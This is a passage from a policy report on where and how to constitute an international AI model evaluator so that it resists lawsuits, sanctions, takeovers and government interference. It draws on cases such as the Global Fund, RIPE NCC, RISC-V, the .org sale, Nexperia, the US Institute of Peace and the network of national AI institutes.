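AFRINIC's crisis might have been shorter if AFRINIC had been a Swiss foundation. When a Swiss foundation has no working board, its supervisor can appoint one, which avoids disputes over who may hire the foundation's lawyers. In a Swiss association, a member or creditor would have to ask a court to appoint an administrator, which is close to what Cloud Innovation did in Mauritius.

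The two countries differ more on freezing money. A creditor in the Netherlands can ask a judge to freeze a bank account before any trial, and the judge normally decides after briefly reviewing the papers, without hearing the other side. In Switzerland, the creditor must show one of the grounds listed in the debt enforcement law, for example that the debtor is hiding assets or preparing to flee. The developer with the €40 million claim would probably find it much easier to freeze an evaluator's account in Amsterdam than in Geneva.

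### Immunity under the Swiss Host State Act

Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007) lets the government grant privileges and immunities to thirteen kinds of institution, including intergovernmental organisations. An institution must also be non-profit, internationally useful and active in international relations, and its presence must be "of special interest to Switzerland". Three of the thirteen kinds could suit an AI evaluator.

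- An international institution is built like an intergovernmental organisation and does work typical of one. It also needs recognition in international law, for which a policy document adopted by a group of states can be enough.
- A quasi-governmental organisation has a similar structure and operates in at least two countries. Most of its members are states or public bodies.
- An "other international body" works closely with states or intergovernmental organisations on tasks that are normally theirs. It must have a key role in its field and wide recognition, and the government may grant it immunities only "by way of exception".

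International non-governmental organisations are not eligible for immunity in Switzerland, so METR, the Californian evaluator, would not gain it just by moving to Geneva. Its chances would be better if several governments gave it an official testing role in a declaration signed at an AI summit.

Switzerland can grant immunities to a private foundation. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council concludes privileges and immunities agreement with GARDP* concerns a partnership that develops new antibiotics. The WHO and a non-profit drug developer founded it in Geneva in 2018 as a Swiss foundation, and it received its immunities in 2021. Lenz & Staehelin's *Switzerland grants international institution status to IFFEd under the Host State Act* reports that the government approved an agreement with IFFEd, an education fund, in December 2025. An evaluator should expect to spend its first few years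 without immunity, and may want to delay its most sensitive work until it has it.

The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *List of the Organizations with Which Switzerland Has Concluded an Agreement* (2024) includes the International Olympic Committee, the World Economic Forum and the vaccine alliance Gavi. The most useful precedent for AI on the list is probably the International Code of Conduct Association, which monitors private security companies and whose members are governments, companies and civil society groups. The agreements differ in how much protection they give.

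The government can also set a time limit on immunities and revoke them if a body abuses them. Agreements sometimes end. The one with SITA, which runs communications for airlines, ended on 30 June 2025.

### What the Global Fund obtained

The Global Fund's founders set it up as a Swiss foundation in 2002 so that it could start work quickly. It was supporting 300 programmes in 130 countries by the time it signed a headquarters agreement with the Swiss government (Global Fund, *Headquarters Agreement signed with Swiss Government*, 2004). The agreement predates the Host State Act but contains the main protections the act now offers.

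The Global Fund is immune from suit and seizure, with almost the same exceptions as in CERN's 2004 protocol. Its archives include "all documents and data storage media belonging to it or in its possession", wherever they are. An AI evaluator should copy this wording, because it would cover a disk holding a developer's model weights, even if a court thought weights were not a document.

Two other clauses would help an evaluator. One bars Switzerland from restricting the fund's publications, which should rule out a Swiss order to take a test report off a website. The other gives outside experts who review grant proposals immunity from lawsuits over what they say and write in that role, so under similar terms a developer could not sue a visiting tester in Geneva over a critical review. The weak points are the Swiss security clause and the two-year notice period, both of which also apply to CERN.

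The fund had to secure its immunities separately outside Switzerland. An agreement on them entered into force in April 2019, when Senegal became the tenth country to ratify it. The Global Fund (2019) counted four more countries that protected it under their own laws: Switzerland, the United States, Uganda and Zimbabwe. The American protection rests on a 2006 presidential order, which a later President can revoke. An AI evaluator would need agreements with far fewer countries, since most leading developers are in the United States and China. But those two countries may be the hardest to persuade.

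### A Dutch registry and an American court order

RIPE NCC, an association in Amsterdam, registers internet addresses for Europe, the Middle East and Russia. It has no immunity, and in 2011 an American court order reached it through the Dutch police.

The FBI was investigating a group that used malicious software called DNSChanger to control infected computers. A US judge ordered the regional registries to prevent any change to the suspects' address registrations, and made clear that the order applied to every registry worldwide, according to the Internet Governance Project. The North American registry seems to have complied without objecting. At the FBI's request, the Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC on 8 November 2011 to lock four blocks of addresses until 22 March 2012.

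RIPE NCC obeyed the police order before consulting lawyers. It then concluded that the article the police had relied on gave them no power to compel anyone to act, and that it could ignore such an order without penalty. It unlocked the registrations in January, but the prosecutor had reserved the right to seize the "RIPE NCC administration" without explaining what that meant.

RIPE NCC also argued that Dutch law did not allow the seizure of data, and that taking its servers would harm every network that relied on the registry. It sued the Dutch state to settle these points. In February 2013 the court dismissed the case because RIPE NCC had not shown a "concrete and realistic threat" of seizure (Internet Governance Project, *Court Says RIPE NCC Has No Standing in Ghostclick Case*, 2013). The court never decided whether the order was lawful. In *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and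 Investigations from Law Enforcement*, RIPE NCC's managing director, Pawlik, told members that an appeal was unlikely to produce an answer clear enough to justify the effort.

The American order had therefore been in effect in Amsterdam for about two months, apparently without a Dutch judge's approval. An evaluator could avoid RIPE NCC's mistake by having a lawyer read any such order before anyone acts on it.

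RIPE NCC now refuses to act on requests that are not legally binding, and sends authorities outside the EU to the treaties on legal assistance. Its *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement Authorities* (2026) explains that the EU's e-Evidence Regulation now lets authorities within the EU order RIPE NCC directly to hand over or preserve evidence in criminal cases, and that RIPE NCC cannot tell the members concerned.

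That regulation covers internet address services and companies that store data for customers. It might not cover an AI evaluator, but it would cover the evaluator's cloud provider. Switzerland is not in the EU, so a foreign prosecutor who wanted records from a Swiss evaluator's own servers would normally have to go through the Swiss authorities.

### Sanctions from Brussels and Bern

As a Dutch organisation, RIPE NCC has to apply EU sanctions. When it finds that sanctions apply to a member, it freezes the registration of that member's IP addresses. The member's network keeps running, but the member cannot obtain more addresses or transfer the ones it has. If someone does not cooperate with the checks or cannot supply the documents, RIPE NCC puts the case "on hold" and applies the same restrictions.

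RIPE NCC's *Quarterly Sanctions Transparency Report (Q3 2026)* (2026) lists 41 such cases in July 2026.

| Country of registration | Frozen | On hold |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 21 | 11 |
| Russia | 1 | 3 |
| Belarus | 3 | 0 |
| Syria | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 16 |

These cases cover 4.8 million IPv4 addresses. Two Iranian members hold about 90 percent of them, and both are on hold, so RIPE NCC has not established that either is under sanctions.

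The checks affect many more people than the sanctions do. Of the 2,172 alerts RIPE NCC had counted by July, 2,021 needed no restriction and 110 were still under investigation. RIPE NCC allows no new addresses or transfers until staff have cleared a possible match with the EU list. CENTR's *How to protect the neutrality of address stewards in Europe* (2021) reports that most of the registry's community wanted a general exemption for internet numbers.

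RIPE NCC has no duty to follow US sanctions, but it checks the US list because Dutch banks pay attention to it. A match can make it hard to invoice a member or receive its payment.

Switzerland is politically neutral, but its law lets the government adopt the sanctions of its main trading partners as well as those of the UN. The government decides case by case. It adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia on 28 February 2022, four days after the full-scale invasion, but later declined to copy the EU's ban on the state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. In August 2022 it froze the assets of Sberbank, a Russian bank that also develops the GigaChat language models, about two weeks after the EU did. While such a freeze is in force, neither an evaluator in Geneva nor one in Amsterdam can accept payment from Sberbank for a test.

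### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions that software gives to a processor. Anyone can use it to design a chip without paying for a licence. Researchers in Berkeley began it in 2010, and the foundation that later managed it was in Delaware.

In November 2019 the RISC-V Foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, said that people around the world would be "a lot more comfortable" if the foundation were not incorporated in the United States. Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears* reports that the US had not restricted its work at the time. In March 2020 it became a Swiss association, the same legal form as the Financial Stability Board, a network of financial authorities. ICANN had also considered a new international status but stayed in California.

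Accounts of the motive for the move differ. RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V* attributes it to general concern about political disruption, and denies that any one country or company was the reason. *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the organisation wanted to avoid possible breaches of US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. Both can be true, since a general worry about disruption would include the sanctions against Huawei.

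RISC-V International's membership grew from 236 in 2019 to over 4,600 in 2025. Its Swiss seat may have helped, but it also made its membership rules more inclusive when it moved, so the growth is weak evidence that the seat itself attracted members.

The move to Switzerland did not reassure American lawmakers. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to require Americans to get an export licence before working with China on RISC-V. They acknowledged the move but noted that much of the work reportedly involved American engineers. By April 2024, the department was reviewing the security risks.

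In another letter, published in September 2025, Senator Mark Warner listed the move itself and Chinese companies' share of nearly half the board as causes for concern (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). He urged the department to consider its "deemed export" powers, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as exporting it. No such restriction seems to have followed. *World working together 'as one ecosystem' on RISC-V chip research* (Shen, 2026) reports that an Alibaba vice-president said in July that companies were still building a single system together.

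CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the move "severely limits" the US government's options, because the government cannot stop a Swiss association from publishing a standard or admitting Chinese companies. The government can still restrict Americans, but then American companies would lose influence over a standard that others would go on developing. CSET points out that something similar happened in 2019, when export controls on Huawei drove US companies out of telecoms standards bodies. The government later made an exception for standards work.

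Powerful American companies therefore had a reason to defend RISC-V. An AI evaluator might not have such support, because some American developers would welcome having one fewer critic if the US government restricted Americans' work with an evaluator in Geneva.

### An evaluator with American staff and suppliers

A Swiss seat would give an AI evaluator some freedom from US sanctions rules. Suppose thirty of its sixty employees are American, and a Chinese developer on OFAC's blocking list asks for a safety test. An evaluator in California would need a licence. In Geneva, the other thirty employees could do the work without one if they kept their American colleagues out of it, avoided dollar payments and used no American cloud service. They would still risk sanctions for giving the developer "material support", and the evaluator might have to do the test without its best specialist if that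 person is American.

Chips subject to US export rules are harder to avoid. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires those data centres to investigate their customers' identity and ownership. An evaluator with Swiss owners would normally pass these checks.

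The legal position is less clear when a Chinese developer asks for its own model to be tested. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule as covering computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies. A short test probably uses too little computing power to count as "significant", but a cautious data centre in Zurich might still refuse to run it.

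If the US government put the evaluator itself on the sanctions list, being based in Switzerland would protect it little more than being based in The Hague has protected the ICC, even if it had immunities like the Global Fund's.

American developers may also need their government's permission to send an unreleased model abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with the easiest access for organisations from eighteen close partners of the United States, including the Netherlands but not Switzerland. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. If a future rule used the same list, an evaluator of American models might be better off in the Netherlands, even though only Switzerland could offer it immunity under the Host State Act.

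## How can a company or non-profit be taken over?

A buyer can take over a company by buying its shares, and can sometimes take over a non-profit by paying the organisation that controls it. A court can suspend an organisation's directors. A government can sometimes dismiss them, especially if the law that founded the organisation gives the government a role in choosing the board. In the three cases below, the buyer failed to get approval after more than five months, while the court and the government each acted within days.

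### The attempt to buy .org

Public Interest Registry (PIR), a non-profit in Pennsylvania, runs the .org domain, where many charities have their websites. PIR has no shareholders, but it has a single member, the Internet Society, which is another American non-profit. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). The sale would have made PIR a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay.

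The deal made some sense for the seller. PIR had paid the Internet Society over $48 million in 2018. A $1 billion endowment earning 5 percent a year would bring in about as much, and the society would no longer depend on one domain. Ethos also offered to limit price increases until June 2027 and to create a "Stewardship Council" that could veto changes to PIR's rules on censorship and personal data.

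ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) explains why these promises did not satisfy the board. PIR's own board would approve the council's members, so the new owners could fill it with allies. The loan would help finance the purchase without benefiting the registry. Ethos said it planned to invest for ten years, but nothing would have stopped it from selling earlier. Prices were also contentious because ICANN had removed the price caps on .org names earlier in 2019, despite over 3,000 comments against the change and only six in favour (IP Twins, 2020).

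Section 7.5 of PIR's contract with ICANN required PIR to get ICANN's written consent to any change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervised ICANN and sent it a subpoena in January 2020. On 15 April he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval", and on 30 April ICANN's board refused consent.

ICANN's board said that Becerra's letter was one factor but did not decide the outcome by itself. That is plausible, since the board had its own doubts about the loan, and a Pennsylvania court had not yet approved PIR's conversion. But California's attorney general can sue a non-profit for departing from its purposes, and Domain Name Wire noted at the time that Becerra might act against ICANN over more than this one deal. According to Gizmodo, which cites *The Register*, his letter unnerved ICANN enough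 to postpone a decision planned for 17 April. Supervision by ICANN's home state therefore helped to block the takeover, and may have been decisive.

Ethos replied that the refusal "sets a dangerous precedent". This concern was reasonable, because ICANN relied on a broad idea of the public interest that a later board could use against any buyer it disliked. PIR was free to apply again if the Pennsylvania court approved its conversion, but the Internet Society gave up the sale and kept PIR.

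### How Nexperia's owner lost control

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech paid over 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) for it between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Zhang Xuezheng, who controls Wingtech, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

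American officials warned the Netherlands in June 2025 that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if Zhang stayed, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, activities and staff for a year. Production could continue as normal, but Karremans could block or reverse the company's decisions, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

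The order left Zhang in his job. The next day, some of Nexperia's board members asked the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam to intervene. According to the law firm CMS, the judges suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director and put the shares under an administrator the same day. Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025) reports that, after a hearing on 7 October, the judges found "valid reasons to doubt sound management".

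Wingtech still owns Nexperia through a subsidiary, but the administrator votes all the shares except one. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the court left this share with the subsidiary so that the subsidiary could attend shareholders' meetings and see company information.

The Dutch government wanted to make sure that Europe could still get chips in an emergency. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the government accused Zhang of improperly transferring assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, and denied any responsibility for his suspension.

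Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025. According to Just Auto, it objected to the Dutch state's role and complained that the lower court had ruled "in a single day" without hearing its side. The complaint about the hearing was fair at first but is weaker now that the lower court has held another one. In February 2026, after that hearing, the lower court ruled that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly and ordered an investigation. It has not yet decided whether there was mismanagement.

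The state's role is harder to assess. The court says the minister's order played no part in its February ruling. But the order and the directors' petition came a day apart, so Wingtech had some reason to suspect coordination. The minister and the directors could instead have been reacting separately to the same events.

China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant in October 2025, and carmakers around the world rushed to find other chips. China lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping late that month, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, calling this a "constructive step". The court's measures stayed in force, and the dispute moved to courts in both countries.

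| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended |
| May | Wingtech sued in Dongguan, China, for 8 billion yuan and the return of control |
| August | The Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, and Nexperia's stakes in Chinese subsidiaries |
| 4 November | Wingtech disclosed that Nexperia was claiming $2 billion from it in Amsterdam |
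| 11 November | The Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia, with penalties of up to €300 million |

Nexperia has in effect split in two. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the court-appointed officials say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, while Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The officials are looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls "expropriation". The officials say they are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake.

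Wingtech also accuses the officials of discriminating against Chinese investors, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). The officials reply that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries. This practical reason to keep the owner out could still apply if the investigation cleared Zhang.

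Wingtech plans to appeal against the November ruling, which it says has no legal effect in China. It lost control of the Dutch company more than a year ago and has not regained it. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026. An AI evaluator with laboratories in both countries could split in the same way into two rival organisations, each holding developers' test records.

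### The US Institute of Peace

Congress created the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent non-profit corporation that works to prevent and end conflicts abroad. The President appoints most of its directors with the Senate's consent, and three seats belong to senior officials, including the Secretaries of State and Defense. The law lets the President remove the appointed directors only on limited grounds, such as neglect of duty.

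In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to shrink the institute as far as the law allowed. On 14 March the administration dismissed the appointed directors. The three officials who remained on the board replaced the institute's president with Kenneth Jackson, who worked at the US aid agency.

Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then led, tried to enter the headquarters the same day, but the institute's employees turned them away. The team got in on 17 March with a police escort. *U.S. Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson* (2025), from the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, calls the episode a "dramatic standoff". By the end of the month the new leaders had dismissed most of the staff and arranged to transfer the building at no charge to the agency that manages federal property.

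The old leaders sued, and Judge Beryl Howell ruled for them on 19 May. JURIST's *US federal judge rules Trump lacks authority* (2025) reports that she found a breach of the rule on removing directors and called the President's actions a "gross usurpation of power". She also declared the transfer of the building void. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings* reports that she considered the institute part of the federal government but not of the executive branch.

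The old leadership was back for less than six weeks. On 27 June the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended Howell's ruling, finding that the government was "likely to succeed on the merits" (*United States Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson*, 2025). The judges pointed to the institute's work in foreign affairs, where the President has wide powers. For example, the institute had arranged informal peace talks between the Armenian and Azerbaijani embassies.

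In November 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused to lift part of that suspension while it waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter* (Alpert, Vayda and Canady, 2025, *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*). The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The institute can still argue that it is not such an agency, and its appeal does not seem to have been decided.

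Some legal protections have survived. In November 2026 an appeals court blocked the firing of the director of Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster (Keys, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump administration's firing of VOA director*). That director ranks below the head of an agency, which may explain the different result. Even if the institute's old board eventually wins, it will have to rebuild an organisation that lost most of its staff in 2025.

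If Congress created an AI evaluator that tested Chinese models or worked with foreign institutes, the President could make the same foreign-affairs argument for dismissing its directors. The President doesn't appoint the directors of an ordinary non-profit like METR, so a government would need another way to take control of it.

### Four defences and their gaps

Founders can write several defences into an organisation's charter, and all of them work better against buyers than against governments.

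A purpose lock is a rule that ties an organisation's assets to its purpose and that its leaders cannot remove on their own. A British community interest company, for example, can generally transfer assets only at full market value or to another body with a similar lock. This prevents insiders from giving the assets away but can still allow a sale at a fair price. The .org deal would have left a non-profit with about $1 billion and transferred the registry to investors. A purpose lock also offers little protection against new directors who claim to be pursuing the old purpose.

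"Public benefit corporation" has two meanings. In California it is a type of non-profit (ICANN is one). In Delaware it is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and a majority of them can normally vote to drop the status. The Delaware version therefore gives honest directors a legal defence for turning down a profitable but harmful contract, but it does not prevent a buyer who acquires most of the shares from taking control.

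A golden share carries a veto over certain decisions, however few shares its holder has. The German search company Ecosia gave one to a foundation in 2018 so that nobody could sell the business without the foundation's consent. But a veto doesn't let the holder put good directors on the board, and the holder may give in to pressure. A court may also be able to suspend the share's voting rights, as the Enterprise Chamber did with nearly all of Wingtech's votes. Governments sometimes hold golden shares, though the EU's Court of Justice has struck down several because they discouraged foreign investment.

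A company can set up a trust whose independent trustees choose some or all of the directors but have no financial stake in the company. The AI developer Anthropic announced such a trust in 2023, which would elect a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could still change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Trustees also cannot prevent a court from suspending the directors they chose or from appointing a receiver, as happened at AFRINIC.

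### An evaluator that someone wants to control

Suppose one of five AI developers wants to take over the forty-person evaluator that tests unreleased models for all five. If the evaluator is a company, a golden share can block the purchase, but the developer could still hire the twenty best testers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection, including two of its three founders, without buying the company. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, but that status did not stop its employees from leaving. In California, where METR is based, an employer generally cannot stop employees from leaving to work for a competitor.

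The evaluator could make a purchase less attractive by copying ICANN's consent clause. Each contract would let the developer withdraw its models and have its test records deleted if a rival gained control of the evaluator. If the other four developers withdrew, the buyer would get the evaluator's office and software but no access to their models. The clause should apply only to a change of control, because a developer could otherwise use it to punish the evaluator for a critical report.

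Debt could compromise an evaluator's independence even if no investor buys it. PIR's planned loan was nearly four times its annual revenue of about $95 million. An evaluator with that much debt could hardly afford to lose a large customer, so it would have a reason to go easy on that customer's models. None of the four defences normally forbids such a loan, so the charter should limit borrowing. A non-profit should also avoid having a single parent, since the Internet Society could agree to sell PIR without asking any other member.

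A government has more ways to gain control, such as through board seats that the charter reserves for officials. A charter with such seats should require independent directors to be present for any decision. Otherwise the officials can run the evaluator alone once the independent directors are gone, as officials did at the Institute of Peace. But under this rule, dismissing the independent directors would leave a board that could not act, and a court might then appoint a receiver.

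A supervisor who can block a sale also has powers that a hostile government could misuse. Becerra's first step was to demand documents from ICANN. An attorney general who disliked an evaluator's findings could likewise demand its files, which might contain developers' secrets.

The hardest case is when a court suspends directors at the request of their colleagues. No charter should rule this out completely, because it must be possible to remove a director who sells test results to a developer. The evaluator can still protect the models through contracts that let developers pause access as soon as a court appoints an outside director, and resume it once they know who can see their files.

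## Does a network of government institutes avoid these risks?

A network of government institutes avoids some of these risks because it owns nothing that a creditor could seize or OFAC could freeze. But it can act only through its members, and each member takes orders from its own government. In 2025 the British and American governments both renamed their AI safety institutes and redefined the institutes' work, and neither needed the consent of the network's other members.

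### The international network of AI institutes

The network's founding document is a statement of intent that governments released at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy had signed it and were possible members, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place. The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

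The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET* on the network's launch announced the results of the first joint test and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The test used Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released for anyone to download, so no developer had to trust several governments with a secret model. Members later tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks.

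In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that Britain became the network's coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

In 2026 the network has worked mostly on evaluation methods. In February the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed points on which members agreed, including that evaluators should state their objectives in advance and make their tests repeatable. Members had not agreed on how much information evaluators should share.

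In July the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

The network does not seem to have legal personality, staff, money or premises of its own. Its members have met alongside research conferences and summits, and British officials coordinate it.

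### What a network gains and loses by owning nothing

If the developer with the €40 million claim objected instead to a joint test by the network, it would have to sue one of the members. The UK institute is part of a government department, which has lawyers and will not run out of money. In the United States, the federal government has not agreed to pay damages for libel or for interfering with a contract, so a claim over lost customers would probably fail. A private evaluator like METR has neither a government department's resources nor this protection from damages claims.

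Because the network cannot sign contracts, a developer must make a separate agreement with each institute that tests its model. If OpenAI gives the British institute an unreleased model, Kenya's institute gets no right to see it. If one member rented a server for all ten to work on, that member's courts and police could get access to everyone's files on it.

Secrecy law makes it harder for the institutes to share results. A US official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, so an American tester who finds something alarming may need permission before telling colleagues in Tokyo. Once the results are in Tokyo, Japanese law governs who can see them. Unlike CERN, the network has no inviolable archives to protect the results.

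Canada's institute has proposed "selective disclosure", under which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons. That is sensible for publication, but the ten institutes would still have to decide whether one member keeps the dangerous questions or each gets a copy. If all ten hold copies, poor security at any one of them could expose the questions.

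### New mandates in London and Washington

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

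Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025) gave Parliament the same explanation ten days later. Their account seems mostly fair, since the institute kept testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. But the same announcement included a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services and support economic growth. Although a separate government unit manages that partnership, the British government now hopes to benefit from a developer whose models its institute tests.

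The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing commercial AI. CAISI still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also evaluates "adversary AI systems", which includes checking them for hidden backdoors.

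The centre has to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and it also helps to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". These aims are legitimate for a national agency but awkward for a member of a network working towards shared standards. If the American delegate argues for a looser testing rule, the other nine members cannot easily tell whether the reason is scientific or commercial.

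The centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, took over as acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test reports.

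The US centre has since moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior officials there. ABC News quotes critics who fear that the government could change or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre would benefit from more money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The claim that its staff now report informally to the White House rests on two anonymous former officials.

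Even its name has changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because an order of 29 September, described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

An act of Congress could make the centre more stable. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. The draft text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Under the bill, a secretary could not abolish the centre alone, but could still choose its leaders and decide what it published. The US Institute of Peace lost its board even though its statute was stronger than this bill.

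The halt in American publications is the most worrying of these changes for an evaluation body that relies on national institutes. The other members lost a source of evidence without anyone having to leave the network or break an agreement.

### Two financial networks

Financial regulators have used networks for much longer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Central bank governors founded it in 1974, and it now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions. It has no legal personality, as Ortino explains in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*. The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that its decisions "do not have legal force".

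The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international organisation owned by central banks, provides the committee's secretariat in Basel. Most of the secretariat's staff are on loan from the committee's members. The BIS has a headquarters agreement with Switzerland that makes its premises and archives inviolable, so the committee's records there are probably well protected even though the committee cannot own anything. An AI network could get similar protection by letting a treaty organisation keep its files.

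A host of this kind can also exclude participants. The Basel Committee's secretariat is at the BIS, and the committee's *Institutions represented on the BCBS* notes that Russia's central bank has lost access to all BIS services and meetings. Russia therefore cannot take part normally in the committee.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation, started in 2009 without legal personality. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed in 2011 to put it on an "enduring" footing, according to the FSB's *Report to the G20 Los Cabos Summit on Strengthening FSB Capacity* (2012). They chose a Swiss association rather than a treaty, a decision that an FSB page (2018) calls a "gradual approach" to making the board an institution.

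The Financial Stability Board (FSB) became an association on 28 January 2013. It promised stronger governance and "greater financial autonomy" (Financial Stability Board, 2013), and signed a formal agreement with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on money and other resources. It could now make contracts in its own name. The change also meant that IMF staff had to propose joining the new association, although the IMF had joined the old FSB in 2010 (IMF, 2013).

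Members gave up little under the current articles of the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025). They keep their own immunities, are not liable for the association's debts and can withdraw at any time. Decisions require consensus and are not binding. The secretary general owes duty "entirely to the FSB", but the chair may hold a job with a member while in office. Mark Carney, for example, chaired the FSB while he was governor of the Bank of Canada.

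| | AI institutes' network | Basel Committee | Financial Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Apparently none | None | Yes, as a Swiss association |
| Secretariat | None known; Britain coordinates | Provided by the BIS | Hosted by the BIS |
| Main source of money | Each member's own budget | BIS and members | BIS, under a multi-year agreement |
| Binding decisions | No | No | No |
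| China is a member | No | Yes | Yes |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has limited autonomy because most of its money still comes from one institution. Its articles of association also give it no immunity, which only a government could grant. National AI institutes could still use a small Swiss association to rent a secure server and sign access agreements, while doing the testing themselves. But the association would hold the assets most worth attacking, and without immunity, a Swiss court could order it to hand over records.

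### Speed, secrets and rivals

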